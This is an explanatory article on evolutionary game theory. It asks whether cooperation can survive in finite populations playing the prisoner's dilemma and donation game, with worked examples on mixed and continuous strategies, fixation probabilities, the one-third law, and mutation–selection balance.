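# Mixed and continuous strategies and the survival of cooperation in finite populations when defection is the Nash equilibrium

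## Why should cooperation die out, and what would it mean to sustain it?

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. It is the standard model of helping a stranger at a loss to oneself. In evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in the 1970s, a population plays the game and strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread, either because successful players leave more offspring or because others imitate them. The textbook result is that cooperation disappears when a very large population plays the one-shot game.

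Some studies nevertheless find that cooperation survives when the population is finite and players may cooperate partly or with some probability. Si, He and colleagues (2024) report in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* that this wider choice of strategies leaves defection as the equilibrium but makes the course of evolution in finite populations less certain, and some cooperation emerges. These findings are compatible, but how impressive the surviving cooperation is depends on how much there would have been if payoffs had made no difference.

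### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker added the name and the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A lone defector gets the temptation T, two cooperators each get the reward R, two defectors each get the punishment P, and a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The order T > R > P > S defines the game.

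The donation game is a simple special case in which a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the example of two people who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Giving blood burdens the donor less than it helps the recipient. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
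|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = b − c = 2 | S = −c = −1 |
| Player defects | T = b = 3 | P = 0 |

Defecting gains the player exactly 1 in either column, because it saves the cost and doesn't change what the partner gives. Game theorists call this property "equal gains from switching" (R + P = T + S). In other prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting can depend on what the partner does, but it is always positive.

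### Why partial cooperation leaves the equilibrium where it was

Suppose that a player cooperates with probability p and the partner, independently, with probability q. The player's expected payoff is the average over the four possible outcomes:

pqR + p(1 − q)S + (1 − p)qT + (1 − p)(1 − q)P

Now hold q fixed and raise p. The expected payoff changes at the rate

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P)

Both brackets are negative in every prisoner's dilemma. The weights q and 1 − q are never negative and add up to 1, so the whole expression is negative for every q. Increasing p therefore always lowers the player's payoff, so p = 0 strictly dominates every p above 0, meaning it earns more against every possible partner. This holds even if the player does not know q, because an average of negative numbers is still negative.

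In the donation game, the long formula simplifies to bq − cp, or 3q − p with the numbers above, so the player's own cooperation, p, only lowers the player's payoff.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. If either player cooperates with a probability p above zero, that player would gain by lowering p to zero, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The same proof works if p is a degree of cooperation, such as the fraction of a full donation, provided that a degree of p earns the same average payoff as a probability of p. If benefits or costs aren't proportional to the degree of cooperation, the proof may not hold.

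### Three kinds of strategy

The models in this field differ in which strategies they allow and how they compute payoffs. A player with a discrete strategy either always cooperates or always defects. A continuous strategy is a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and the player receives the expected payoff for that level. A mixed strategy is the probability, also between 0 and 1, that the player cooperates rather than defects in each encounter, and the payoff depends on the moves the two players actually make.

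In the donation game, a player at 0.7 can meet a player at 0.2 only if strategies are continuous or mixed, because discrete strategies are limited to 0 and 1. With continuous strategies, the player at 0.7 earns 3 × 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.1 and the player at 0.2 earns 3 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.9 every time they meet. With mixed strategies, each player either cooperates or defects, with probability 0.7 or 0.2 of cooperating, so each encounter has four possible outcomes.

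| Move of the player at 0.7 | Move of the player at 0.2 | Chance | Payoff at 0.7 | Payoff at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 14% | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 56% | −1 | 3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 6% | 3 | −1 |
| Defects | Defects | 24% | 0 | 0 |

The averages are again −0.1 and 1.9, so the dominance proof also covers mixed strategies. But a single encounter never produces those averages. The two players earn the same payoff in 38% of cases, and the more cooperative player earns more in 6%. A player who chooses whom to imitate after one such encounter will sometimes copy the more cooperative player because of a lucky draw.

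Authors use these words differently. In *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009) give players their expected payoffs, so their "mixed" strategies are continuous ones in the sense above. The scale of the game also varies between papers. Si and colleagues set R = 1 and P = 0 and measure the strength of the dilemma by r, which equals c/(b − c) for a donation game. Their simulations varied r between 0 and 0.2, where the benefit is at least six times the cost. This is a much milder dilemma than the game with b = 3 and c = 1, which has r = 0.5.

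### Why cooperators vanish from an infinite population

The usual model of a very large population is the replicator equation. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, give it in its general form: a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With x as the share of cooperators and only two strategies present, it becomes

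dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperators' payoff − defectors' payoff)

The population is well mixed, so everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A cooperator then expects a payoff of 3x − 1 and a defector expects 3x. The difference is −1 whatever the value of x, so dx/dt = −x(1 − x), which is negative as long as both types exist. If half the population cooperates at the start, the share of cooperators at time t is 1/(1 + e^t), which is 0.7% after five units of time and less than 0.005% after ten. Both types earn less as x falls, and the average payoff, 2x, drops from 1 towards 0.

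For any other prisoner's dilemma, the payoff difference is x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P). This is the expression from the dominance proof with x in place of q, and it is negative for the same reason.

Allowing partial cooperation does not stop cooperation from dying out. In the donation game, the higher of two cooperation levels earns less than the lower by c times the difference between them, so its share always shrinks relative to the lower's. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* cites a more general theorem that under any "payoff monotone" dynamics, in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster, the share of a strictly dominated strategy goes to zero. However, the replicator equation cannot create a strategy that was absent at the start. If the least cooperative players in a simulation's initial population are at 0.2, the population converges to 0.2, and cooperation survives only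 because the modeller left out lower levels.

### Chance in a finite population

In a population of N players, a sequence of random events replaces the equation. Two rules for these events are common in the literature.

In the Moran process, each player's fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the selection intensity. At each step one player reproduces, with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces a randomly chosen player, so the population size N stays constant. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that the same step can describe learning, where a random player looks for a teacher and is more likely to choose a fitter one. Fitness must stay positive. A lone cooperator in the donation game earns −1 and has fitness 1 − 2w, so w must be below one half.

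Fermi imitation, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics, avoids that limit. A learner and a role model meet at random, and the learner copies the role model with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gain))

where the payoff gain is the role model's payoff minus the learner's, and β is the selection intensity. Some papers write 1/κ for β.

In the donation game with N = 100, a cooperator's average payoff is lower than a defector's by 1 + 3/99, or about 1.03. The 3/99 arises because cooperators cannot receive their own help. The probability that a defector who meets a cooperating role model switches to cooperation is 50% at β = 0, 47% at β = 0.1, 26% at β = 1, and about one in 30,000 at β = 10.

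Values of β from different papers are comparable only if the papers compute payoffs the same way. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) adds up a player's payoffs over all partners instead of averaging them. With 99 partners, this multiplies every payoff difference by 99, so a seemingly weak β of 0.1 has the effect of a β of 9.9 with averaged payoffs. When selection is truly weak, the choice of update rule matters little. *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak, 2007) showed that the Moran process and Fermi imitation then give a mutant the same chance of taking over.

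Under either rule, the number of cooperators can rise even though cooperators earn less. Drift is the part of this movement that does not depend on payoffs. When β = 0, all movement is drift, and the number of cooperators is as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. It has no tendency to return to the middle, so it eventually reaches 0 or N. Without mutation it stays there, because nobody is left playing the missing strategy for others to copy. The takeover of a whole population by one strategy is called fixation.

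The fixation probability of a single mutant has a simple neutral value. When payoffs have no effect, each of the N players present today has the same chance of being the one whose strategy everybody eventually carries. Exactly one of them will be, so the chance is 1/N for each, and k/N for a group of k. When payoffs do have an effect, what counts is the ratio γ of the chance that the mutants lose one member to the chance that they gain one. Traulsen and Hauert derive the exact result:

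fixation probability = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ₍N−1₎)

where γ₁ is the ratio when there is one mutant, γ₂ when there are two, and so on. If every ratio is 1, the denominator is N and the formula returns 1/N. Ratios above 1, which are what cooperators face in the donation game, push the probability below 1/N but never to zero.

Drift matters less in larger populations. In Traulsen and colleagues' approximation for large populations, the random part of the change in x is proportional to 1/√N, so a population of 10,000 has a tenth of the noise of a population of 100. As N approaches infinity, the noise vanishes and, for weak selection, x follows the replicator equation.

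### Three things "sustain" can mean

A claim that a finite population sustains cooperation can mean that cooperation persists, that selection favours it or that it is stable. Every later result fits at least one of these meanings, and each requires different evidence.

Cooperation *persists* if its long-run average is above zero. This condition is weak enough that mutation alone can satisfy it. Suppose a learner adopts a random strategy with probability u instead of copying anyone. If u = 1, half the population cooperates on average, however much cooperators give up. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) describes prisoner's dilemmas in finite populations where selection always opposes cooperation, yet the average level of cooperation rises with the mutation rate because the population moves closer to the neutral mixture.

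Selection *favours* cooperation if it makes cooperation more common than it would be under neutrality. The neutral average is one half, both for two strategies with unbiased mutation and when mutation draws new levels of cooperation uniformly from 0 to 1. An average of 30% in either case therefore means that cooperation is persisting against selection, even though 30% exceeds the infinite-population prediction of zero.

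Some papers instead test whether the fixation probability of a lone cooperator exceeds 1/N, the neutral value. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues introduced this test for games in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), and *Public goods games on any population structure* (2026) still uses it. Passing the test means that selection helps cooperators replace defectors. Cooperators may still be less common in the long run, because the fixation probability of a lone defector among cooperators may also exceed 1/N, and by a wider margin. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* (2026) calls the case where both probabilities exceed 1/N instability, and says that selection favours cooperation only when the cooperator's probability is above 1/N and the defector's is below it. When mutations are rare and only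 two strategies exist, the strategy with the higher fixation probability is more common in the long run.

Cooperation is *stable* if selection opposes every mutant. For finite populations, Nowak and colleagues split this into two requirements: a single mutant must have lower fitness than the residents, and its fixation probability must be below 1/N. Neither requirement implies the other. A mutant may do badly while it is rare and well once it is common, and the one-third law gives the condition under which, for weak selection, the later advantage outweighs the early disadvantage. *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* proves that such cases exist at every finite population size.

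In the one-shot donation game, no positive level of cooperation, full or partial, meets the first requirement, so none is stable. Suppose everyone in a well-mixed population cooperates at level p and one mutant cooperates at a lower level p′. The mutant out-earns the residents by (p − p′)(c + b/(N − 1)), which is positive for every N. A simulation that settles at a positive level is not evidence of stability, because without mutation every finite population eventually settles on a single strategy, and drift can determine which one.

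## What does a finite population do to plain cooperators and defectors?

In a population of 100 where payoffs make no difference, one cooperator among 99 defectors has a 1% chance of eventually taking over. The donation game lowers that chance because cooperators earn less than defectors whatever the mix. An exact formula gives the size of the reduction for the two discrete strategies. Ordinary drift never raises the chance above 1%. A few models reverse selection in the cooperators' favour, but each adds an assumption to the basic game about births, population size or the environment.

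### From single steps to a takeover

Let φ(j) be the probability that everyone ends up cooperating when j players cooperate now, so that φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1. At the next step the number of cooperators rises by one with probability U(j), falls by one with probability D(j), or stays where it is. The chance of an eventual takeover must be the same on average after the step as before it, so the possible gain balances the possible loss:

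U(j) × [φ(j + 1) − φ(j)] = D(j) × [φ(j) − φ(j − 1)]

Traulsen and Hauert rearrange this equation to show that each additional cooperator adds γⱼ = D(j)/U(j) times as much to the takeover probability as the previous one did. The first cooperator adds φ(1), the second adds γ₁φ(1), the third adds γ₁γ₂φ(1), and so on. The N contributions must sum to 1, so φ(1) is 1 divided by 1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + …, which is the general formula for a single mutant.

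In the donation game under Fermi imitation, γ is the same at every stage. The number of cooperators can change only when a cooperator and a defector meet, and either of them is equally likely to be the learner. So γ is simply the chance that a cooperator copies a defector divided by the chance that a defector copies a cooperator, which works out as exp(β × payoff gap). The long sum becomes a geometric series:

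cooperator's fixation probability = (γ − 1)/(γᴺ − 1)

The formula for a lone defector among cooperators has 1/γ in place of γ. With b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100, the payoff gap is about 1.03, and the two formulas give these results.

| Selection intensity β | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 0.95% | 1.05% |
| 0.01 | 0.57% | 1.59% |
| 0.1 | 0.0004% | 9.8% |

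At β = 0.001, a lone cooperator and a lone defector have nearly the same chance of taking over the population, and almost 99% of lone defectors die out despite their higher payoff. At β = 0.1, a lone cooperator has about a 1 in 275,000 chance of taking over.

The Moran process has no such tidy formula, but Nowak and colleagues found an approximation for weak selection that works for any two-strategy game. For a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma it reads

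N × fixation probability ≈ 1/(1 + (w/6) × [N(T + 2P − R − 2S) + 2R + S + T − 4P])

With the same payoffs and N = 100, the square bracket equals 306. At w = 0.001 the right-hand side is 1/1.051, so the cooperator's fixation probability is 0.0095. Exchanging R with P and S with T changes the bracket to −306 and gives the defector a fixation probability of 0.0105. The neutral value of 0.01 lies between the two, so selection opposes cooperators replacing defectors and favours the reverse. If mutations were rare and equally common in both directions, the population would still cooperate about 47% of the time, compared with 50% under neutrality.

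Cooperators are less likely to take over larger populations. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, showed that the fixation probability of a dominated strategy shrinks exponentially as N grows, while that of the dominant strategy levels off above zero. For w = 0.001 and the payoffs above, a lone defector's fixation probability levels off near 0.1%. Pires and Broom (2022), in *More can be better*, examined all 24 orderings of the four payoffs. In their systematic tests of the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperator's fixation probability fell with every increase in N, though they did not prove that it always does. The defector's can fall at first and then rise towards its limit.

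Antal and Scheuring also found that, although payoffs make a cooperative takeover rarer, a lone cooperator that does take over needs on average exactly as many steps as a successful lone defector. In a neutral population the average is N(N − 1), or 9,900 steps for 100 players.

### Nobody receives their own gift

The payoff gap of 1.03 exceeds the cost of cooperating because players cannot be their own partners, and the excess depends on the size of the population. Suppose j of the N players cooperate. A cooperator has N − 1 possible partners, of whom j − 1 cooperate, and so earns b(j − 1)/(N − 1) − c on average. A defector also has N − 1 possible partners, but j of them cooperate, and so earns bj/(N − 1). The defector is ahead by

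c + b/(N − 1)

The second term disappears in an infinite population, but in a small one it can be larger than c. In a population of two with b = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator loses 1 and gives 3 to its only rival, so it ends up 4 behind.

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, drew the general conclusion that selection in a finite population rewards players both for raising their own payoff and for lowering everyone else's, because success depends on doing better than competitors. A stable strategy does some of both. Schaffer called such behaviour "spiteful" and showed that it becomes more pronounced as the population shrinks.

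The same calculation shows when a player benefits from harming others. If a player gives up k to reduce each partner's payoff by h, its payoff relative to the others changes by h/(N − 1) − k. The player therefore benefits only if h is more than 3k in a population of four, or more than 99k in a population of 100. Some biologists object to calling this "spite" because the actor gains from weaker competition, which makes the harm selfish.

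A more valuable gift can therefore make things worse for the giver. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* recounts Forber and Smead's 2014 point that raising the benefits of prosocial behaviour can lead selection to favour spite. In a donation game among ten players, raising the benefit b from 3 to 9 widens the defectors' payoff lead from 1.33 to 2, even though it quadruples each player's payoff in a population of cooperators.

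Small populations can even eliminate help that benefits the helper. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with two strategies, A and B. Against A, A earns 3.1 and B earns 3. Against B, A earns 1.02 and B earns 1. A is the better choice in both cases and takes over an infinite population. But when an A meets a B, A gets 1.02 and B gets 3. Selection favours B in populations of up to 21, and A has the advantage both at every stage and in fixation only in populations of 102 or more.

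Could the population size work the other way in some prisoner's dilemma and put cooperators ahead? The answer is no, and the proof takes one line. With j cooperators, a cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's is

[(j − 1)(R − T) + (N − j − 1)(S − P) + (S − T)]/(N − 1)

In a prisoner's dilemma, R < T, S < P and S < T, so the first two terms are never positive and the third is always negative. Cooperators therefore earn less than defectors in populations of any size, so every γ is above 1 and a lone cooperator's fixation probability is below 1/N at any selection intensity.

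The payoff gap between defectors and cooperators is largest in very small populations, yet cooperators come closest to the neutral benchmark there. The figures below are for Fermi imitation with β = 0.01, b = 3 and c = 1.

| Population size | Defectors' lead | Lone cooperator takes over | As a share of 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 49% | 98% |
| 10 | 1.33 | 9.4% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.57% | 57% |
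| 1,000 | 1.003 | 0.00004% | 0.04% |

A takeover in a population of two needs one lucky step. In a population of 1,000 it needs a net gain of 999, with the odds slightly unfavourable at each step. For the donation game, Nowak and colleagues' approximation reduces to 1/(1 + (w/2)[c(N − 1) + b]), which shows both effects. The b is the penalty for not receiving one's own gift, and it stays the same size while the cost term grows with N. Small populations protect cooperators by weakening selection in general, which more than makes up for the larger payoff gap.

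### The one-third law

Some strategies have a better chance in finite populations than the infinite model predicts. In a coordination game, where each strategy does best against itself, drift may carry a mutant strategy through the early stage when it earns less than the residents.

For weak selection and a large population, Nowak and colleagues found that such a mutant has a fixation probability above 1/N if it earns more than the residents when mutants make up one third of the population. Write A for the mutant's strategy and B for the residents'. The condition is

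A's payoff against A + 2 × A's payoff against B > B's payoff against A + 2 × B's payoff against B

The fraction one third comes from the formula for the fixation probability. When selection is weak, each γⱼ is close to 1 minus w times the mutants' payoff advantage with j mutants present. The advantage at j = 1 enters all N − 1 products in the sum γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + …, the advantage at j = 2 enters N − 2 of them, and the advantage at j = N − 1 enters only the last. Each stage's weight is therefore proportional to the number of residents left, so early stages count for more. With those weights, the average share of mutants is (N + 1)/(3N), which approaches one third as N grows. Traulsen and Hauert explain intuitively that, over the course of an invasion, a mutant meets its own type about a third of the time and residents the rest of the time.

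Another example from Taylor and colleagues shows where the law holds and where it fails. Against A, strategy A earns 2.9 and B earns 2.2. Against B, A earns 1.8 and B earns 2. The two strategies do equally well when A makes up 2/9 of the population, so A has the higher payoff at one third and meets the law's condition. In populations of 10 to 76, a lone A is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, although it starts at a disadvantage. From 77 upwards it is less likely. Selection is strong in this example because payoffs translate fully into fitness, and in a large population strong selection removes the rare A players before drift can help them. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* stresses that the law depends on taking weak selection first and a large population second, and suggests that no similar rule may hold when the population size fluctuates.

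For the prisoner's dilemma, the one-third law's condition is R + 2S > T + 2P, which always fails because R is less than T and S is less than P. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the left side is 0 and the right side is 3. The condition can hold for strategies that do better than their rivals once they are common, such as tit-for-tat in a repeated game. In the one-shot donation game, a cooperator trails a defector by the same amount whatever the share of cooperators, including at one third.

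### Which strategy is stable?

The two requirements for stability in a finite population, that a lone mutant must be less fit than the residents and that its fixation probability must be below 1/N, can now take a form that is easy to check. For defectors facing a cooperative mutant, and with weak selection for the second, they are

1. S(N − 1) < T + P(N − 2)
2. R(N − 2) + S(2N − 1) < T(N + 1) + P(2N − 4)

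With b = 3, c = 1 and N = 100, the first inequality is −99 < 3 and the second is −3 < 303, so defection satisfies both. Swapping R with P and S with T gives the inequalities for a population of cooperators facing a lone defector. These are 297 < 195 and 597 < 291, so cooperation satisfies neither. The same holds in every prisoner's dilemma and at every population size, because cooperators always earn less than defectors.

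The first condition ensures that mutants start at a disadvantage, but the second is needed because they can still have a good chance of taking over. Nowak and colleagues give an extreme case in which mutants do slightly worse than the residents when alone but earn enormous payoffs from one another. A lone mutant has roughly an even chance of producing a second one before it disappears, and after that the mutants are almost certain to take over. Under weak selection their fixation probability can approach one half even in a very large population, yet the residents would still count as stable by the infinite-population definition.

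Nowak and colleagues also describe a game in which only the dominated strategy is stable in populations of 2 to 17, both strategies are stable from 18 to 21, and only the dominant one is stable from 22 upwards. This result does not carry over to cooperators, because it depends on the dominated strategy earning more than the dominant one when the two meet. In a small group, the dominated strategy then gains by lowering its rivals' payoffs. A cooperator who meets a defector gets the lowest payoff in the game and leaves the defector with the highest.

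### A penalty for variance

Everything so far assumes that a higher average payoff is an advantage. John Gillespie showed in 1974 that a higher average number of offspring is not always an advantage in a finite population, because variation in that number is a handicap.

Suppose there is one individual of each of two types. The steady type always leaves two offspring, while the variable type leaves one or three with equal probability, which also averages two. The steady type has two thirds of the offspring when the variable type leaves one and two fifths when it leaves three, for an average of 53%. A large brood also increases the total number of offspring, so the variable type's share rises less in a good year than it falls in a bad one. This effect fades in a large population, where one brood hardly changes the total.

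Shpak's *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number* gives Gillespie's result that effective fitness equals the mean number of offspring minus 1/N times the variance, where N is the population size. The winner can therefore depend on population size, as in this invented example.

| | Mean offspring | Variance | Effective fitness, N = 100 | Effective fitness, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady type | 1.00 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
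| Variable type | 1.01 | 3 | 0.980 | 1.007 |

The type with the steadier number of offspring wins in populations below 200, and the more variable type wins in larger ones. Cooperators could likewise win in small populations if defectors have more offspring on average but a much less predictable number.

Ordinary births do not produce enough variance for this. If offspring are born one at a time and at random, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. One extra expected offspring then adds one to the variance, which lowers effective fitness by 1/N, far less than the extra offspring raises it.

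Wang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large*, worked out how much variance is needed to reverse selection against cooperation. Their players play a donation game in a population whose size fluctuates around a carrying capacity M, the number that the environment can support. Payoffs raise both the expected number of offspring and its variance, and δ₂ is the variance that comes with each extra expected offspring. By Gillespie's formula, that offspring is worth 1 − δ₂/M, which is negative if δ₂ exceeds M. Wang and colleagues derive the same condition, δ₂ > M, for selection to favour cooperation in the full model.

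Cooperators gain an advantage only if births vary greatly. In a population of 100, δ₂ must exceed 100, whereas Poisson births have δ₂ = 1. Wang and colleagues reached such values in simulations with litters of random size. To make δ₂ large enough, they had to assume that higher payoffs made litters rarer but larger. The gain for cooperators was also small. With M = 100, δ₂ = 140 and half the population cooperating at the start, their formula gives a 0.5007 probability of a cooperative takeover, compared with 0.5 under neutrality. They ran 50 million simulations to measure differences of this size. The model assumes that selection is weak and that the population returns to its carrying capacity much faster than the mix of strategies changes. In a slowly growing population, the requirement on δ₂ is easier to meet because it has to exceed only the initial number of individuals.

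Wang and colleagues point to marine animals with highly unequal numbers of offspring, and to social contagion, where a few people may influence many. Neither example shows that higher payoffs raise the variance by the required amount.

In this model, the benefit b drops out of the equation for the cooperators' share, and a higher cost c improves their prospects once δ₂ exceeds M. Wang and colleagues describe the effect as a reversal of the sign of every payoff. Cooperators then spread because they earn less than defectors, and a player who threw away c without helping anyone would have the same advantage.

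### Cooperators that enlarge their population

In an earlier model, cooperators' advantage comes from what they produce. Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, studied organisms that release a substance that benefits all their neighbours, including those that don't make it. An example is the enzyme invertase, which yeast uses to break down sucrose. Making the substance lowers a producer's birth rate by a fraction ε. With infinitely many individuals, non-producers always take over, and the population then shrinks because none of them makes the substance.

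A population made up only of producers is larger than one made up only of non-producers, and this matters when populations are finite. Say the producer population has 200 members and the non-producer population has 100. If production did not lower a producer's fitness, a lone producer would take over the non-producers with probability 1/100, and a lone non-producer would take over the producers with probability 1/200. The larger population is harder to invade because a single mutant starts as a smaller fraction of it.

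A cost works against this advantage. With N₁ for the size of the producers' population and N₀ for that of the non-producers, both calculated without the cost, the condition that Constable and colleagues derive amounts to

ε < ln(N₁/N₀)/N₀

If cooperation doubles a population of 100, it can lower the birth rate by at most 0.69% and still pass the test. For a population of 10,000, the limit is a hundredth of that. The test compares the two takeover probabilities with each other, not with the neutral value.

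Unlike the reversal through offspring variance, this one works with Poisson births, but it requires a very small population and cooperators that raise the carrying capacity appreciably at a tiny cost. Constable and colleagues consider such a small population unrealistic for a well-mixed yeast culture, so they divide the population into patches. When migration between patches is rare and the enzyme does not spread from one to another, the largest tolerable cost doubles, because patches of producers also send out more migrants. Only the patches then need to be small, and the whole population can be any size. In a simulation with 10,000 patches and a cost of 2%, producers increased when births and deaths were random and disappeared when they were not. More migration or a more mobile enzyme weakened the effect, and too much of either removed it.

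Constable and colleagues compare their results with an experiment with yeast strains grown on an agar plate. Non-producers that started at 1% of the population declined and were undetectable after around 800 generations. The model predicts this decline, but so does the simpler explanation that producers on a plate live next to other producers and get most of the enzyme they make.

### Randomness from outside

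Kim and Son (2026), in *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation*, placed cooperators and defectors on a line with empty sites and let the quality of each site vary. When quality changed at random from moment to moment, cooperators prevailed under a wider range of conditions, but the whole population also died out under a wider range. Fixed differences between sites had almost no effect. Empty sites already help cooperators in this model by separating groups of them from defectors, so the noise changes the range of conditions under which an existing advantage holds.

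Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, kept the population well mixed and made the payoffs themselves random. Each generation, one shock changes the payoffs of all players together. Such shocks do not average out in a large population, so the effect does not depend on N being small. For weak selection, the cooperators' share x changes in the direction of

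cooperators' average payoff − defectors' average payoff + (½ − x) × (difference in exposure to shocks)²

The last term pushes the population towards an even mix, because shocks that favour different strategies at different times help whichever is rarer. If the shocks are proportional to the payoffs, with strength k, the expression for the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 becomes −1 + k²(½ − x). When k = 2, cooperators increase if their share x is below ¼ and decline if it is above, so the two strategies coexist. When k is below about 1.4, defectors still take over.

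The shocks behind these numbers are large. Wang and colleagues scale k by the selection intensity, which is 0.1 in their simulations. At that intensity, k = 2 means that payoffs fluctuate with a standard deviation of 6.3 times their average. In about 44% of generations the shock reverses the sign of every payoff, so cooperators earn more than defectors and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, the cooperators' share in this example stays below one half however strong the shocks become.

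## How much cooperation survives when strategies form a continuum?

If players of the donation game can choose any level of cooperation from 0 to 1, a finite population cooperates more on average than it would with only full cooperators and full defectors. In one example below, with 98 players, average cooperation is 10% on the continuum and 0.005% with two strategies. Selection opposes cooperation in both cases, so the average stays below the 50% that mutation and drift alone would produce. Cooperation is higher on the continuum because it contains many strategies that cooperate a little and earn almost as much as full defection.

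### A balance between mutation and selection

Mutation prevents a finite population from settling permanently on a single strategy. If each new player adopts a random strategy with probability u instead of copying its parent, the population spends a fixed share of its time in each possible composition in the long run, regardless of its initial composition. This long-run distribution is the mutation–selection equilibrium.

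Two populations with the same long-run average level of cooperation can behave very differently. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* describes the case of two strategies whose payoffs don't affect which one spreads. If the mutation rate u is below 1/(N + 2), which is about 1% for a population of N = 100 players, all or nearly all players use the same strategy most of the time. Above that threshold, the population is usually close to an even split. The average is one half in both cases, but when mutations are very rare, the whole population cooperates for half the time and defects for the rest.

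Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2009), in *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, found a way to calculate the averages when payoffs do matter. In equilibrium, the effects of selection and mutation on a strategy's share must cancel on average. For n strategies in the Moran process, this gives

average share = 1/n + N × (1 − u)/u × average change due to selection in one step

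The last term is hard to calculate because it depends on the equilibrium. But if selection is weak, payoffs hardly alter how often each mix of strategies occurs, so Antal and colleagues could use the frequencies from a neutral population instead. They then needed only the probabilities that two or three randomly drawn players have the same strategy.

Fitness in this model is 1 + δ × payoff, where δ is the selection intensity. The approximation requires Nδ to be well below 1, where N is the number of players. This is much stricter than requiring δ to be small. With 1,000 players, δ = 0.01 is too large because Nδ is 10.

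### From a list of strategies to a continuum

Tarnita and colleagues divided the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal steps, treated each step as a separate strategy, applied the formula for m strategies and let m grow without limit. Players earn expected payoffs, so choosing actions at random adds no noise to their payoffs. A mutant's level of cooperation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, regardless of its parent's level.

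Tarnita and colleagues derive a density that shows how common each level p is. Without selection the density is 1 at every level, and they call a level "favoured" if its density is above 1. Two quantities determine the density. A(p, q) is the expected payoff of a player at level p against a partner at level q.

When mutations are rare, at most two levels are usually present at once, so a level's success depends on its contests with each of the others:

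L(p) = average over q of [A(p, p) + A(p, q) − A(q, p) − A(q, q)]

The bracket is positive if p risk-dominates q, meaning that it earns more against an opponent equally likely to play either.

When mutations are frequent, all levels are present in roughly equal numbers all the time. A level then does well if it earns more than the average player:

H(p) = average over q of A(p, q) − average over r and q of A(r, q)

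At any mutation rate, the density is

1 + δN(1 − u) × [L(p) + Nu × H(p)] / [(1 + Nu)(2 + Nu)]

Tarnita and colleagues say that they have no intuitive explanation for why the two conditions combine in such a simple way.

They worked through a game between hawks and doves, in which a mixture can be the most common strategy. The donation game is simpler. Its payoff is A(p, q) = bq − cp, and the benefit b cancels out of both conditions. This leaves L(p) = c(1 − 2p) and H(p) = c(1 − 2p)/2, so the density becomes

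1 + δNc × (1 − u)/(1 + Nu) × (½ − p)

The abundance of each cooperation level p falls linearly as p rises, so full defection is the most common level and full cooperation the least common, whatever the mutation rate. With 100 players, c = 1, δ = 0.001 and rare mutations, full defection is 5% more common than it would be without selection, and full cooperation is 5% less common.

Every level of cooperation below one half has a density above 1, so cooperating 40% of the time counts as a "favoured" strategy. It does well because the average mutant cooperates 50% of the time and loses even more by doing so. Its success therefore doesn't mean that selection favours cooperation.

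In other prisoner's dilemmas the line may curve, but it still falls from p = 0 to p = 1. For rare mutations its slope is proportional to p(R − T) + (1 − p)(S − P), the expression from the dominance proof, which is always negative. The density can cross 1 at a different point, such as 0.53 instead of 0.5 when T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Tarnita and colleagues also proved that, under weak selection, adding intermediate levels of cooperation never changes which of the two pure strategies is more common. The continuum therefore can't make full cooperators overtake full defectors, although the average level of cooperation can still rise.

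### Why the average falls only a third as far

For weak selection and rare mutations, the two formulas give the following averages in the donation game.

| Available strategies | Average cooperation | With N = 100, c = 1, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation and full defection | ½ − δNc/4 | 47.5% |
| Every level from 0 to 1 | ½ − δNc/12 | 49.2% |

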